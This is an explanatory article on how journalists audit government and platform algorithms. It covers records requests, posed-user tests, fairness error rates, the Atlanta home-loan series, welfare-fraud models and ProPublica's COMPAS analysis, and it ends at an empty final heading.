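# How journalists audit algorithms with public records and posed users, and where these methods fail

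## What a journalistic audit of an algorithm is

An algorithm is a series of steps for reaching a result. Public bodies and companies use algorithms to score, rank and sort people, for example to estimate which defendants are likely to reoffend, choose which benefit claims to review, or decide who sees an advertisement. In a journalistic audit, reporters systematically test such an algorithm independently of its operator and publish their method with their findings. They do this in two main ways. An open-records request, also called a freedom-of-information request, is a legal demand for documents or data that a public body holds. In a posed-client test, the investigator acts as an ordinary customer, advertiser or user and records what the system does.

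An audit has to be systematic because one strange search result proves very little. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes YouTube uploaders who marked their videos as replies to popular news clips and put cleavage in the preview picture, hoping that YouTube would recommend them next. A viewer might see one such recommendation for any number of reasons, but it becomes evidence about the algorithm when it recurs across many tests. An audit can still be small. The Reynolds Journalism Institute counts one reporter's five-day study of Google's LGBTQ news results as a do-it-yourself algorithm audit. The Global Investigative Journalism Network, with the Pulitzer Center, has also produced a handbook for journalists, the *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*.

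### Who else audits

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. By that definition, a consultancy, a regulator and a newspaper could all audit the same hiring program. Their audits would differ mainly in who sets the scope and whether the auditor can compel access.

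An operator can hire its own auditor, as the hiring-software company HireVue did with the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue defined the audit's scope, and critics later accused the company of misrepresenting the result. Most AI audits are internal, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), so the public doesn't always hear of them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of AI hiring tools, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of DNA-analysis software, cites studies in which an audit could satisfy that law and still assess bias incompletely.

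Regulators can examine more of a system than reporters usually can. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes the "bias audit", a narrow outside test of one hypothesis, from the "regulatory inspection", which covers the whole system and the staff and procedures around it. An inspection needs the operator's cooperation or statutory powers. Reporters usually have neither, so they do bias audits, which can miss problems they weren't designed to test for. A test that finds no difference by gender, for example, doesn't rule out other kinds of discrimination. Unlike newspapers, regulators can also impose penalties, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

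Journalistic audits are harder to distinguish from academic research. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that most aimed at publication and seldom demanded concrete change. Among the studies of specific products, models or algorithms, only 14 percent of abstracts contained the word "accountability". Rigour doesn't separate the two kinds of audit, since the researchers judged audits by The Markup, a data-driven news outlet, often more thorough and reproducible than some academic work. They also rated journalism the most consequential of the fields they compared, but this rating is weaker evidence about journalism as a whole because they examined only The Markup and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, two of the most prominent outlets.

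### What an outsider gets to see

What a reporter can conclude depends on what they could access. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) sort investigations by access in *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms*. Slightly rearranged, their scheme has five levels.

- Outcomes only, such as who received a loan or whom an agency flagged: these show whether groups fared differently, and leave the reason open.
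- Scores with outcomes: a reporter who can match each score to an outcome label, the record of what later happened in the case, can count the program's mistakes and see on whom they fell, as ProPublica did in 2016 with the criminal risk score COMPAS.
- Code: reading it can expose bugs, and shows which inputs the program uses and whether it makes the calculation that officials describe.
- A model that runs: with the stored, trained model (the model file) a reporter can change one input, leave the rest alone and see whether the score moves.
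- A live service that answers queries: this permits the same experiment from outside, on the version that people actually meet, for as long as the operator leaves that version in place.

The levels overlap. Chicago's police had a program that scored people on their likelihood of involvement in a shooting, and the city published the scores of 399,000 people, without names, along with much of the information behind them. Reporters for The New York Times never saw the program, but they ran a regression, a statistical fit of the scores against the inputs. They found that youth and having been a victim of crime were associated with a higher score, while gang membership counted for relatively little, contrary to what the police had stated.

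A live service is the least stable thing to test. According to Diakopoulos in *The Algorithms Beat*, Google changes its search algorithm 500 to 600 times in a typical year, so a finding about search results applies only to the weeks when they were collected.

### Five designs from 2014

Sandvig and colleagues also drew up the typology that later researchers mostly start from. It has five designs, all of them for Internet platforms.

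In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program itself. The precedent is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system. Travel agents and competitors noticed that it often listed one of the airline's own flights first, even when that flight was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that such disclosure would achieve much today. Modern platforms feed so much personal data into their programs that nobody can predict the behaviour by reading the code, and expert programmers have disagreed publicly about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code does. Julia Angwin, formerly of ProPublica, argues similarly in *Why algorithmic accountability reporting needs to go beyond transparency* for auditing the decisions an algorithm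 makes.

The remaining designs do not require access to the program's code. A noninvasive user audit gathers what people saw in their ordinary use of a platform, through a survey or shared data. Because the auditor doesn't vary anything, causes are hard to establish. A scraping audit sends a site repeated automated requests; a journalist at The Atlantic used one to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted films. In a sock puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users through decoy accounts with invented profiles. In a crowdsourced audit, many real people make the queries and send in what they saw. Sandvig and colleagues preferred this last design, partly because a program acting as a user risked breaking the US anti-hacking statute, while a person paid to act like a program probably did not. They found this legal distinction absurd. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical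 methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) gives regulators nearly the same list, with a separate entry for tests that use a platform's programming interface.

Posed-client tests fit this typology easily. They are sock puppet audits when software does the posing and close to crowdsourced audits when people do. Open-records work fits badly because requests often produce a spreadsheet of past decisions, which none of the five designs really addresses. A request that produces code or a model file does lead to a code audit. Sandvig and colleagues had private platforms in mind, while records laws mostly cover public bodies.

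### Counting the mistakes

A finding of bias usually depends on a few fractions. In an invented example, a city's program scores 200 benefit recipients, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and flags some of them for a check. Investigators then check all 200, flagged or not, and find out whom the city had overpaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid and flagged | 28 | 14 |
| Overpaid, not flagged | 12 | 6 |
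| Correctly paid but flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Correctly paid, not flagged | 48 | 74 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 40% | 20% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 7.5% |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted event, here an overpayment, occurs. It is 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. Precision is the share of flagged people who were overpaid, which is 28 of 40 in group A and 14 of 20 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of overpaid people the program missed (12 of 40 in group A and 6 of 20 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of correctly paid people it flagged (12 of 60 and 6 of 80). Statistical parity means that the program flags both groups at the same rate. It does not hold here, because the program flags 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

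The city can correctly say in the program's defense that a flagged person in either group has a 70 percent chance of having been overpaid. A correctly paid person in group A can reply, also correctly, that she is nearly three times as likely to face a pointless investigation as a correctly paid person in group B.

The city can't easily fix this either. Suppose the program flags more people in group B until the false positive rate there also reaches 20 percent, or 16 of the 80 people who were paid correctly. Even if it now catches all 20 people who were overpaid, only 20 of its 36 flags are correct, so precision in group B drops to 56 percent. This happens because the groups have different base rates of overpayment. Anyone who reports one of these measures as "the" bias of a system has made a choice about fairness, whether or not they say so in the article.

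Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on what the algorithm is used for. Trielli and Diakopoulos compare restaurant inspections with bail decisions. In restaurant inspections, a false positive wastes an inspector's time and a false negative leaves a dirty kitchen open. In bail decisions, a false positive keeps a low-risk person in jail and a false negative releases a dangerous one. Most people would agree on which error is worse for restaurants, but they don't agree for bail.

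Real records rarely fill the whole table. An agency that investigates only the people it flagged never learns which of the others it paid correctly and which it missed, so precision is the only one of the three accuracy measures a reporter can calculate. If the records show only outcomes by group, a reporter can check only statistical parity.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcome

Nobody can tell from this table whether belonging to group A raised any one person's score. Unequal treatment means that a trait changes the result, as when two files match in everything except the trait and the program flags only one of them. Unequal outcome means that groups fare differently, for whatever reason. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 academic audits, counts both as discrimination.

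A program can produce a gap between groups without treating otherwise identical files differently. If the city's program never receives the group as an input, changing a file's label from A to B doesn't affect the result. The gap can still remain because of a proxy variable, an input that stands in for the trait. Postal codes are the usual American example, since segregated neighbourhoods make them strong predictors of race.

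Reporters generally use paired tests, in which two applications or profiles differ in one trait, to look for unequal treatment. Records of past decisions mostly show unequal outcomes, and a reporter who wants to claim more than that has to rule out other explanations one at a time.

### Housing testers and loan tapes

Posing as an applicant began as civil-rights work. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination together. These groups and researchers had no civil-rights statutes to enforce, so they could only try to persuade. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. The results showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across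 the country and influenced federal policy.

Two human testers always differ in more than race, however carefully a researcher matches them. Social scientists therefore turned to correspondence studies, in which the applicants are fictitious and the researcher controls every line of the application. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and applicants with Black-sounding names heard back markedly less often. This method gives researchers more control but covers less of the hiring process. In a later review of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 followed the process as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, and the review found substantial further discrimination after that point. Vecchione and colleagues call this a "thin slice" and warn that algorithm audits have the same limitation,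 since a test of a risk score leaves out what the judge does with the score.

The housing audits estimated a rate of discrimination for a whole market, so no particular landlord mattered. By contrast, Google handles up to 98 percent of searches in some countries, so an audit of search engines there is effectively an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits would look more like investigative reporting than like a representative survey, and would meet organised corporate opposition.

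Bill Dedman's series "The Color of Money", which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published in May 1988, was a precursor of the records method. It examined decisions made by bankers rather than an algorithm, but later audits of government scores followed the same procedure. Federal law required banks to report the location of each home loan by census tract, a small statistical neighbourhood. *How study of home loans in metro Atlanta was carried out* (Dedman, 1988) explains that the newspaper used the federal Freedom of Information Act to get those reports on computer tape, then matched them with census data on race and income.

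Most of the work was making the neighbourhoods comparable. Dedman counted a tract as white or non-white only if at least 80 percent of its residents were. He dropped the richest tracts, because no non-white tract was that rich, and the poorest, where many households could not have afforded to buy a home. He also dropped every tract whose housing stock had grown by 10 percent or more, because new suburbs attract loans and most of Atlanta's were white, so including them would have widened the lending gap. That left 64 middle-income tracts, of which 39 were white, 14 black and 11 integrated. In 1984, banks and savings institutions made four times as many loans per 1,000 single-family structures in the white tracts as in the black tracts. The ratio rose to 4.7 in 1985 and 5.4 in 1986.

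The bankers replied that fewer homes came up for sale in black areas and that fewer black people applied. In *Atlanta blacks losing in home loans scramble*, Dedman (1988) checked the first claim against real-estate records for 16 of the neighbourhoods. The bankers were partly right, since homes in the white areas sold twice as often. But banks and savings institutions financed 35 percent of the home loans in the white middle-income areas and 9 percent in the black ones. Dedman could not settle the second claim, because the law kept figures on applicants confidential and only two of 88 institutions volunteered theirs. One of the two, Georgia Federal, rejected 5 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of black applicants. These rates were not adjusted for income or credit history.

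The evidence for an unequal outcome was very strong, but the article's claim that race "consistently determines" lending went slightly beyond it. Outcome data by neighbourhood can't show whether a loan officer would have treated the same applicant differently if they had been of another race. Power Reporting's *The Color of Money*, a page on Dedman's own site, credits the series with expanded federal disclosure of loan data, and later researchers did have better records. Holloway and Wyly (2001) studied Atlanta again, using data on individual applicants that Dedman had been unable to obtain. Their earlier update, *"The Color of Money" revisited* (Wyly and Holloway, 1999), had found only slight improvement by the mid-1990s.

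### Algorithmic accountability reporting

By the early 2010s a handful of reporters were using these methods to investigate software. Nicholas Diakopoulos, then a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, named the practice algorithmic accountability reporting and explained how to do it in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014). He argues that even a secret program can be examined at two points, its input and its output. A reporter who can see both can vary the input, watch how the output changes and build up a theory of what happens in between, which he calls reverse engineering. If only the outputs are visible, she has to guess at the inputs. New York's news organisations were in that position when they obtained the city's teacher rankings through a records request. The scores were very noisy, with a correlation of only 24 percent between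 the same teacher's results across different classes, and nobody outside could see the criteria used to produce them.

Two of his cases show how much the difference matters. In 2012 The Wall Street Journal simulated visits to online shops from different places and with different browsing histories. At the office-supply chain Staples, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pricing pattern. The same year ProPublica collected thousands of emails that Barack Obama's presidential campaign had sent in different versions to different people, and asked recipients to fill in a survey about themselves. ProPublica could observe the emails but couldn't control what the campaign knew about anyone. In one instance it reported that the campaign was targeting by age, but its reporters learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with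 age.

Diakopoulos concludes that correlation does not show cause or intent, so reporters still have to interview the people who built the system about why it behaves as it does. He also passes on a practical warning from Michael Keller of The Daily Beast, who tested which misspelt words the iPhone did not correct. Keller began with the phone's programming interface, but found that a real phone corrected some words that the interface did not. He had to start again with simulated phones and a script that imitated a person typing.

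The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, so an agency could refuse to release software it had bought from a company. A reporter who collected data from a website might face legal action under the anti-hacking statute. Diakopoulos told reporters to get legal advice and proceed despite these obstacles. He suggested they try a records request, see whether reverse engineering is possible, and write up the method so that others can repeat it.

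## Asking a public body for the parts of an algorithm

Officials may refuse an open-records request for "the algorithm" by calling it too broad. An agency that scores people holds many separate records, such as a contract, a staff manual, code and a file of past cases, and each supports a different kind of finding. Before filing a request, a reporter has to find out which of these records exist and what the agency calls them.

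### Finding out that the system exists

Agencies often don't announce the algorithms they use. The New Orleans police used network-analysis software from Palantir for six years to identify people likely to commit or suffer violence. Key members of the city council did not know about it until Ali Winston reported it in The Verge in 2018. Two weeks later, the mayor's office said it would not renew the contract, according to Nieman Lab's *Holding algorithms (and the people behind them) accountable is still tricky* (2018).

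The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18 percent of countries require disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses. The Netherlands and Canada have public registers. The US federal government publishes inventories of its AI systems, but agencies change their answers between editions. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that the Department of Veterans Affairs answered a question about personally identifying information for nearly all its entries in 2024, then left it blank for all 159 in 2025. Saving every edition is useful because an old one may hold an answer that the agency has since removed. In Britain, the Public Law Project keeps an unofficial register. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reported that in September 2025 the register listed nine automated tools in welfare administration, six of which had minimal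 public information.

The first clue that a public body uses an algorithm is often one sentence in a long official document. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the main welfare benefits, mentioned "cutting-edge artificial intelligence" on page 63 of its 2017–18 annual report. A campaign group asked about the line in July 2019, as it recounts in Privacy International's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2*. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) collected 51 requests about the department's automated fraud detection from WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people file requests and anyone can read the replies. The department's annual reports had prompted more of these requests than any other kind of document.

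Some of this reading can be automated. *Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools* (Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee, 2021) describes Algorithm Tips, a program that scans US government websites for documents that may reveal a new system. Experts and paid crowd workers rate the documents, and reporters receive them as leads. Eight journalists used the program for eight weeks, both for specific leads and for background on the subject.

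### Press questions first, then named documents

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent more than a hundred records requests in eight European countries for its investigation of welfare-fraud algorithms. It usually first asked the agency's press office a few harmless questions. Gabriel Geiger, who led the work, listed them at an event held by mySociety, the civic-technology organisation behind WhatDoTheyKnow. He asks which AI software the agency uses, what it is called, what types of data it takes in and whether a private company is involved. The answers help him write a more specific records request. They also show whether the agency uses machine learning or something simpler, and how cooperative it is likely to be.

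The wording of a request then has to suit the local law. Geiger said that requesters in Britain can ask an open question, such as what a piece of software is called, while those in the Netherlands have to ask for a specific document. He wasted a lot of time at the start by sending the same template to every country.

Lighthouse published its template in *How We Did It* (2023), a guide for the Pulitzer Center, with a difficulty rating for each item.

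| Record | Rated difficulty | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data or privacy impact assessment | Easy | What risks does the agency acknowledge, and has it reduced them? |
| Caseworker handbook | Easy | How much do staff know about the system, and how do their decisions feed back into it? |
| Technical documentation | Medium | How did the developers build the system? |
| Performance evaluations | Medium | How well does the system do its job, and by what criteria? |
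| Input variables | Medium | Does it use protected traits or obvious proxies? |
| Source code | Hard | What did the developers decide by hand? |
| Model file | Hard | Which groups get higher scores? |
| Training data | Very hard | Do the past cases represent the population? |

The guide gives no question for technical documentation. The question in the table is inferred from what Lighthouse received under that heading, which was a handbook for Rotterdam's data scientists.

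European and British data protection law requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, so an agency can't easily say it never wrote one. Even a heavily redacted assessment can be informative. Currie and Spring learned from one of the DWP's assessments about a model trained on a million live cases.

Handbooks matter because officials often say that a human makes the final decision. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the mySociety event that British councils sorted benefit applicants into high, medium and low risk. Staff could raise an applicant's rating in rare circumstances but could never lower it. The councils still counted this as human involvement, so they did not have to tell applicants about an automated decision.

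A performance evaluation can save a reporter much of the work of an audit. The DWP's Advances Model scores people who ask for an early loan against their first benefit payment, and the department's own fairness analysis found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. But the department chose the tests, so the reporter still needs to check which groups and error measures it left out.

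A variable list shows what goes into the model but not how much each variable counts. Source code can also show whether the developers chose the variables or let the program select them.

The main question to ask about training data is how the agency chose the cases. If inspectors mostly investigated one neighbourhood, most of the confirmed fraud in the data will come from there, and a model trained on it will tend to rate people who live there as more likely to commit fraud.

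### Why code alone cannot produce a score

In a simple points system, the programmer writes the rules directly, such as "add two points if the claimant is under 30". Anyone who has the code can work out a claimant's score by hand.

In machine learning, a programmer writes instructions for finding patterns in past cases, and the computer follows them and stores the result in a model file. For Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system, the result was several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a person. The code for scoring a new claimant loads this file and runs the claimant's details through it. Rotterdam first sent Lighthouse the source code and documentation without the model file, so Lighthouse could not calculate any scores.

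A reporter who has the code and the training data can retrain the model. Because training often involves random choices, the new model may differ slightly from the one that scored real people, and an agency can use that difference to dispute the findings.

### Why scores alone cannot give error rates

Suppose a city releases the scores of 1,000 benefit recipients, 300 of whom scored high enough to be investigated. If investigators found overpayments in 240 of those 300 cases, precision was 80 percent. If they found overpayments in 30 cases, it was 10 percent. The scores are the same either way. A reporter can use them to compare how often the program flags each group, but needs the outcome labels, which record what investigators found, to know how often it was wrong.

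The Lighthouse guide also lists, under the model file, the question of which groups are misjudged more often, but reporters can't answer it from that file without outcomes. The template has no separate entry for outcome labels, probably because training data normally contain them. A reporter who expects the public body to refuse to release training data should therefore ask for the outcomes separately.

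The best outcome records come from cases that an agency checked at random. Currie and Spring found that the DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of claims that the Advances Model did not score as high risk, without telling them which claims these are. The results of these checks would let an outsider estimate how many incorrect claims the model misses. The DWP refused a request for the model's error rate.

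A reporter who has both the scores and the inputs can reconstruct a formula. Like The New York Times, Rob Arthur ran a regression on the Chicago police's risk scores, using records that other news organisations had obtained. In his regression, the inputs accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the scores (an R-squared of 0.98), and the secret program turned out to be a simple linear model, in effect a weighted sum. Nieman Lab reported that a private university had developed the algorithm, so records law did not necessarily cover it, and that journalists had sued for access. Arthur could describe the formula anyway. His close fit is strong evidence of how Chicago calculated the scores, but it doesn't show whether people with high scores were later involved in shootings.

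### Filing in parts

Geiger divides a request into three tiers. He first asks for documents that any large computer project should have, including impact assessments, the codebook for the underlying database, and the contract or tender. He then asks for caseworker manuals, the full list of variables with their weights, and performance evaluations. He asks for source code, training data and the model file last.

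Geiger said an agency that receives the whole list at once "will just freak out" and release nothing. A reporter who requests the documents in stages can learn the exact names of later documents from the early ones, and already has enough for a first story if the agency then refuses to release the code. Staged requests can be slow. Dutch agencies commonly take six months to respond, so three rounds can last a year and a half. British agencies officially have 20 working days to respond, but may take longer.

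Another tactic is to send the same request to many bodies. Several dozen councils used the risk ratings that Hurfurt described, and the company Xantura was the largest supplier. Hurfurt asked a few dozen councils for their documents, received slightly different ones from each, and pieced together a detailed account. He also found that no appeal could obtain all the characteristics behind the scores, because the councils did not have a complete list. Xantura had told them in writing that it would not share one.

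### Refusals, reviews and people's own files

A British requester whose request is refused can ask the agency for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and finally appeal to a tribunal. Hurfurt appealed to a tribunal over the DWP's impact assessments after the Commissioner upheld the refusal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*. In the requests that Currie and Spring studied, the department usually refused on the ground that fraudsters would use the information to cheat.

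Some of these requesters got documents by persisting. In four of the 51 cases, the department released documents only after a complaint to the Commissioner. One person asked for impact assessments in February 2022, was still corresponding with the department a year later, and eventually received eight, heavily redacted. Others who asked for the same kind of document and accepted the first refusal got nothing. The Lighthouse guide rates impact assessments "easy", but its ratings reflect one newsroom's experience. In Britain, getting these assessments could take a year and a complaint to the regulator.

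Lighthouse negotiated with Rotterdam's officials during its appeal and filed new requests whenever the officials stopped responding. Its reporters believe they would never have obtained the model file through the formal procedure alone.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them. Lighthouse asked welfare recipients in Rotterdam to use this right to obtain their risk scores and the variables behind them, which helped to establish whether the algorithm had led to a person's investigation. One man learned that his mental health problems had contributed to his score. Such replies are good evidence about individual cases, but a handful of volunteers can't show how the system treats a whole group. Many recipients were afraid to speak to reporters at all.

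### Checking what arrives

The first thing to check is whether the release is missing anything. Lighthouse discovered the gap in Rotterdam's release only by searching through the code. Agencies also sometimes send more than they intended. Rotterdam accidentally gave reporters key information, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

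Comparing copies of the same document can reveal text that was redacted in one of them. The DWP released one impact assessment to three requesters, and the third received a much less redacted version. Reporters also need to check what the department means by its terms, because its replies often used "data matching", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably. Data matching compares a claim with other records, such as a student-loan file, to find contradictions. A reporter who mistakes it for a predictive model may spend months asking for a model file that doesn't exist.

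A genuine document can also be wrong. Essex Police use facial recognition software from Corsight, and Hurfurt said that the force's equality assessment cited a test of a different company's algorithm as evidence that Corsight's was fair. An impact assessment is the agency's own account of its system, so the reporter still has to check it against the system itself.

### Records that someone made for another purpose

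Some useful records, such as the home-loan reports behind Dedman's Atlanta series, exist because a law or contract required someone to keep them.

Insurers in many US states have to file their pricing methods with a regulator. In 2020 The Markup and Consumer Reports examined a formula Allstate had proposed for adjusting car-insurance prices, using documents the company had filed in Maryland. They found that the formula would have given the biggest spenders larger increases than other customers. Reporters can use rate filings to examine a private company's formula even though records laws don't apply to the company.

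System usage logs record who ran a search, when, and for what stated reason. Police in Danville, Illinois, released search logs from Flock, a network of licence-plate cameras, under a records request. In 2025 the news site 404 Media used them to show that local officers around the country had run searches related to immigration enforcement. The system's buyers may not have expected this use. The logs could not show how accurately the cameras read plates.

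### How often requests succeed

Two law professors, Robert Brauneis of George Washington University and Ellen Goodman of Rutgers, sent 42 requests to public agencies in 23 US states about six predictive programs. Six agencies never replied, and seven replied at first and then stopped. Twelve said they had no material about algorithms. Three asked for large sums, and two requests ended up in court. Five agencies sent the non-disclosure agreements they had signed with vendors. Only six provided some material about the algorithms, ranging from training data to emails. Brauneis gave these figures at a conference, according to Nieman Lab, and they account for 41 of the 42 requests.

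Currie and Spring's more recent count covers 51 requests from April 2018 to early 2025. The DWP fully answered seven, partly answered 24, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information requested in the other four.

The matching 14 percent success rates in the two studies are a coincidence, because the studies count different things. Brauneis and Goodman's six successes include every body that sent some relevant material, while Currie and Spring's seven are requests that the department answered without withholding anything. If partial answers count, the British figure rises to 61 percent. The Brechner Center's *Dark Desert Methodology* (2025) notes the same problem in studies of records requests generally, where some researchers score anything short of full release as zero.

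A full answer isn't necessarily useful. One of the seven showed only that a data-matching service was not part of a separate national anti-fraud programme. The most important document in the collection, the fairness analysis of the Advances Model, came from a request that the department only partly answered. The British sample covers one department and one website, so it can't be used to estimate a national rate.

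Part of the variation comes from the agencies themselves. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent an identical request, not specifically about algorithms, to 248 US state agencies. The responses depended partly on the strictness of the state's law, but also on the agency's function, policy mission and leadership. Katherine Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, requested algorithms from US government agencies and found their disclosure practices inconsistent. The DWP was inconsistent even with a single document. It completed the fairness analysis in February 2024, turned down two people who requested it or a related equality assessment, then released the analysis to a third in August.

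Campaigners believe that access in Britain is getting worse. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* lists information that the Department for Work and Pensions once disclosed and now withholds, including the programming languages it uses. Full answers don't decline steadily in Currie and Spring's data. Three of the 21 requests up to May 2022 received one, compared with none of the next 12 and four of the last 18. The redactions are better evidence for the campaigners, because the department lightly redacted its data-sharing agreements from 2019 to 2021 but blacked out much of the later impact assessments that described its models.

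## Comparing risk scores with what happened in the COMPAS audit

ProPublica obtained a large set of risk scores through a records request in Florida, but no record of which ones had turned out wrong. Its reporters had to label the outcomes themselves by looking up what each person did after the county scored them. ProPublica published the story, *Machine Bias*, on 23 May 2016. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method and includes enough of the counts for readers to redo the arithmetic.

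COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, the company that sold it, is now called equivant. In Broward County, staff usually went through a questionnaire with defendants the day they were booked into jail or the day after. The software turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10 and labelled 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

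### Why Broward County

ProPublica picked COMPAS because it was one of the most popular risk scores in the United States and courts increasingly used it before trial and at sentencing. Hardly anyone had checked such tools for racial bias. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 of them and found only one or two US validation studies for most, often by the tool's developers. Desmarais told ProPublica that the data on racial bias "do not exist".

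Broward County was a convenient choice because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. Its figures are not a national sample.

### From 18,610 people to 7,214

The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters excluded scores from parole, probation and other stages because the county mainly used COMPAS before trial, which left 11,757 people. Each had at least three scores, for the risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. ProPublica analysed the scores for reoffending and violence.

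To find out what happened after people were scored, the reporters downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. These files did not link scores to later arrests, so the reporters matched people by first name, last name and date of birth. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) had used the same technique in a study for the sheriff's office. Clerks sometimes mistype names and birth dates, which can attach one person's arrests to another person's score. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15, a rate of 3.75 percent with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points either way.

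The reporters also had to decide what counted as reoffending. They used Northpointe's own target, a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment, and measured it by new arrests in that period. This was a sensible choice because the company had little reason to object to its own standard. The reporters left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes that came before the assessment. They also dropped anyone for whom they could find no arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment, because they could not tell which case the assessment belonged to.

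These exclusions and the requirement for two years of follow-up reduced the main table to 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found that one of the exclusions removed the last 756 people on ProPublica's list for no apparent reason, although many of them would have qualified. Barenstein was an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission but did this work independently of the agency.

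### The four counts

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Northpointe had written in its user guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The reporters then compared the predictions with the outcomes, as a Salvation Army researcher had done in 2006 with another risk score and 532 men on work release.

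| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Arrested again, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not arrested again, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

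COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The opposite mistake, a low rating for someone police arrested again, was much more common among white defendants.

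The matching errors can't explain this gap. If 3.75 percent of these 6,150 people had the wrong outcome, that would be about 231 people. Even if all of them were Black defendants whom ProPublica had wrongly placed among the 805, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be about 37 percent.

The score for violent crime had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. ProPublica also reported that this score was correct only 20 percent of the time, but that figure is precision, which covers only the people rated medium or high. Across all defendants, the score was right about 70 percent of the time. That is still less accurate than rating everybody low, which would have been right 89 percent of the time because violent rearrests were rare.

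### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe mainly argued that a judge at a bail hearing can't use a false positive rate, which describes only people who didn't reoffend, because nobody knows yet whether the defendant will. The judge does have the score, and needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, since among defendants rated higher-risk, police later arrested 63 percent of those who were Black and 59 percent of those who were white. Northpointe added that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates.

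The company also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, which inflates the false positive rate. ProPublica had already tried counting only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, and found false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* called this disparity starker. The ratio between the two rates does rise, from about two to three, but the gap falls from 21 to 11 percentage points, so the disparity affects fewer people.

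ProPublica's answer on base rates is weaker. It relied partly on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds that a person will reoffend. The rating multiplied those odds by 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. Its own table shows the reverse: 59 percent of the higher-scoring white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the higher-scoring Black defendants. Although the rating raised the odds less for Black defendants, their odds were higher to begin with.

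### Why both sets of figures are right

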